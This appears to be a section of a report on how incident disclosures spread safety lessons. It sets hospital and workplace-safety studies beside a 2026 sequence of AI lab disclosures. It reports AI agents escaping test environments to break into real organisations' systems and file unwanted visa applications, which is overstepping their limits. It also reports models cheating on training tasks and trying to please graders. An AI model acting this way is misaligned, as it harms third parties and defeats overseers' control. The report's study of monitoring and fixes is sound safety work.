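More investigations won't help much if they lead to weak fixes. In *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (2017), Kellogg and colleagues reviewed 302 investigations over eight years at an American academic medical centre. Only 106 proposed solutions, 731 in total. The most common were training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reinforcing an existing policy (15.2%). Several types of event kept recurring despite repeated investigations.

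Training and reminders are attractive because they are cheap, quick and unlikely to offend managers. But they leave the hazard in place and rely on people to avoid it, as the poster about the drug boxes did. They are also easy to record as done, since a hospital can prove that 400 nurses attended a course much more easily than it can prove that fewer patients now get the wrong drug.

### Why it is hard to show that harm fell

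Reporting schemes are hard to evaluate because they usually arrive with other reforms, as on the railways, and because they change how many errors get recorded. When the FAA made it safer for air traffic controllers to report errors, recorded errors rose sharply. A scheme that prevents harm can therefore look like a failure if the increase in reporting outweighs the reduction in harm.

Organisations also tend to introduce reforms after an unusually bad year. Suppose a rail yard averages 10 accidents a year, has 16 in one year by bad luck and then sets up a reporting scheme. The yard would probably have about 10 the next year even if the scheme did nothing. Managers would see accidents fall by about 38% and might sincerely credit the scheme.

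When accidents are rare, it also takes years to tell whether a scheme prevents them. Suppose a yard has 20 derailments a year and its new scheme prevents a quarter of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need eleven years of data from before the scheme started, covering about 220 derailments, and another eleven years of data from afterwards. The yard would have replaced much of its equipment and staff in the meantime. Pooling many yards would be faster, but only if they use the same definitions and introduce the scheme at different times, so that researchers can compare yards that have it with yards that don't yet.

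Workplace safety research shows that better study designs are possible. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces. Because the selection was random, a bad previous year or a more careful employer is unlikely to explain the difference.

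Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) examined the effect of publicising safety violations. In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces that had violated safety rules, generally when the fine exceeded a certain amount. Workplaces with fines just above that amount were much like those just below it, except that OSHA publicised their violations. Johnson found that a press release led other workplaces to follow the rules better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

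This is some of the best evidence that news of one organisation's failure can reduce harm at others. Johnson's evidence suggests that the employers mainly wanted to avoid a costly reaction from their own workers, so they may not have learned anything new about safety. If the same is true of AI companies, publishing a failure could change other companies' behaviour more than a confidential alert with the same technical details, but it could also make the company that failed less willing to report next time. However, OSHA's press releases covered violations that inspectors had found, while most AI disclosures come from the companies themselves.

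### One disclosure leads to another

There is no comparable study of AI. The best evidence so far is a sequence of disclosures in July and August 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its own test records and stops its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three break-ins by its models |
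| 25–28 July | Agents in AISI's test act against real people and organisations |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and the three affected organisations |
| 28 July | AISI's security monitoring raises an alert |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 4 August | AISI publishes its incident report |

OpenAI's disclosure almost certainly led Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic says so, and it began searching for the same kind of event two days after the disclosure. It might eventually have found the break-ins anyway, but it probably found them sooner because of the disclosure.

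AISI found its incident through a security alert about its own systems, so it was not next in the chain, although the table might suggest it was. The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic may have made AISI more willing to publish, since it could present its case as one of several, but nothing in its account shows this. This leaves one well-documented case of a disclosure leading another laboratory to search.

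The lesson from OpenAI's disclosure also came too late for AISI. AISI's agents began misbehaving four days after the disclosure, in a test with open internet access and no purpose-built monitoring. AISI's staff had some reason to think OpenAI's case didn't apply to them, because OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed environment, while AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

Anthropic had a more relevant warning to give, because by Friday 24 July it knew that Mythos 5 had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test. The next day, agents in AISI's test began to misbehave, and Mythos 5 accounted for most of the misbehaviour. Anthropic's account says it notified its testing partner and the affected organisations the following Monday, but mentions no warning to other organisations testing the model. A short confidential message to those organisations on the Friday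 might have led AISI to pause its runs before the weekend. Anthropic would have had to send the message before understanding what had happened, and AISI staff would have had to read it and act the same day.

A shared vendor could also spread lessons faster. Stan notes that The Next Web linked breaches at three laboratories to one vendor. A customer that finds a fault in a vendor's test environment protects only its own tests if it keeps the fault to itself, but telling every customer at once could prevent several incidents.

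The disclosures also had a second, slower effect, because other developers could turn the published details into tests. Anthropic built simulations based partly on the incidents at OpenAI and AISI to see how its own models would behave. It also searched recent internal tests of unreleased models and found several faulty set-ups that the models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in outside the test environment. Anthropic might never have looked for these near-misses without the summer's disclosures.

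### No sign yet of fewer incidents

It is much harder to say whether any of this reduced the number of incidents. Searches like Anthropic's raise the count of known incidents, at least at first, and companies have not published how many comparable tests they ran before and after the summer.

Even a few months without a break-in would be weak evidence of improvement. Anthropic knows of four break-ins by its models in roughly the first seven months of 2026. If break-ins happened independently at the same average rate, there would be an 18% chance of having none in the next three months, even if nothing had improved. Anthropic also paused many tests after July. Pausing tests prevents incidents, so a fall in incidents during the pause doesn't show that the tests will be safer when they resume.

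Some later failures suggest that lessons spread slowly even within one company. Anthropic's agents submitted 19 of their 20 unwanted visa applications in August, after the company had published its report on the July findings. Its first response had concentrated on cybersecurity tests, which these agents weren't running. But the problem was similar, because in both cases agents that couldn't reach a practice target acted on a real one.

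The lessons may have spread even more slowly between organisations. AISI warned in August that nearly impossible tasks seem to push models towards breaking limits, and at the end of that month Anthropic published advice to check that a task can be solved. In October, Trajectory Labs gave an impossible task to the agents that tried to break into Epoch AI's website. Trajectory may have known of the warnings and made the task impossible on purpose, but it would then have had a reason to keep the agents away from live websites.

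### Fixes and the causes they address

After its incidents, Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a set of practices. They match the weaknesses that investigators found quite closely:

| Weakness in the tests | What Anthropic now asks of testers |
|---|---|
| The environment was online by mistake | Check before every test that the only outside connection is to the model itself |
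| The instructions wrongly said there was no internet access | State limits as instructions ("do not access the internet"), not as facts |
| The instructions didn't say which systems were allowed targets | List the permitted targets and actions |
| Agents couldn't reach the intended target | Confirm that the task can be solved |
| Nobody was watching for the problem as it happened | Monitor the test live and end any run that exceeds its limits |

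These fixes are mostly stronger than the training courses and reminders in the hospital study; a sealed connection, for example, works even when everyone is tired. But they deal with the test environment, and Anthropic also wanted to know what had made its models willing to do harm.

One suspected cause was faulty training tasks that reward a model for cheating. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

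This is stronger evidence about a cause than investigators usually get after an accident, because Anthropic could change one thing and compare the results. An airline, for example, can't train a crew to be careless to test whether that causes a crash. The experiment shows that training on enough faulty tasks can make a model dangerous in this way, but not that faulty tasks caused the break-ins, since the model was trained on a high concentration of them and attacked only simulated systems. Anthropic considers cheating during training only one possible contributor.

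Anthropic had already acted on a milder sign of the same problem. In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model was addressing comments to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. They took this as a sign that it was trying to please its graders, so they discarded three days of training and changed the tasks before continuing. Nothing had gone wrong outside the company at that point. Organisations should learn from near-misses in this way, though Anthropic's later incidents show that the response did not remove the wider problem.

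### Has anyone checked the promised changes?

In August, AISI promised to tighten control of internet access, add live monitoring, and review how it designs tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, which is some reassurance. But the Centre is not an independent judge of controls it helped to build, and no outside test of them seems to be public.

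AISI also promised to search its past tests for similar behaviour. It had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Like Anthropic's searches, this scan could have missed cases nobody thought to look for.

Anthropic tested its new monitors on its own earlier incidents, with mostly good results. But most of what the public knows about its other changes comes from the company itself. In August it wrote that it had restarted its cybersecurity tests with the new measures in place, and that outside testers had resumed with the new practices. These practices are commitments, such as checking every connection before every test, and they work only if the checks are done well. Anthropic has also said that it will regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with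 clear criteria for what it reports and when. Such criteria would help outsiders notice when a report is missing.

The most important outside check should be METR's investigation of Anthropic's four break-ins. By 9 September, the two organisations had signed an extendable agreement for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. If the work started when Anthropic announced it, the first eight weeks ended on 4 November. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December.

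Jurkovic and colleagues' review of Anthropic's risk report was a separate project, done with less access than METR now has. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on 16 October that METR researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as its employees do.

With that kind of access, METR could check some of what outsiders now have to take on trust. It could search for incidents that Anthropic's own reviews missed, test the new monitors on failures they were not built to catch, and check whether staff still dismiss correct warnings. AISI said in August that it wanted METR to review its own incident too, but the two had not yet agreed what the review would cover.
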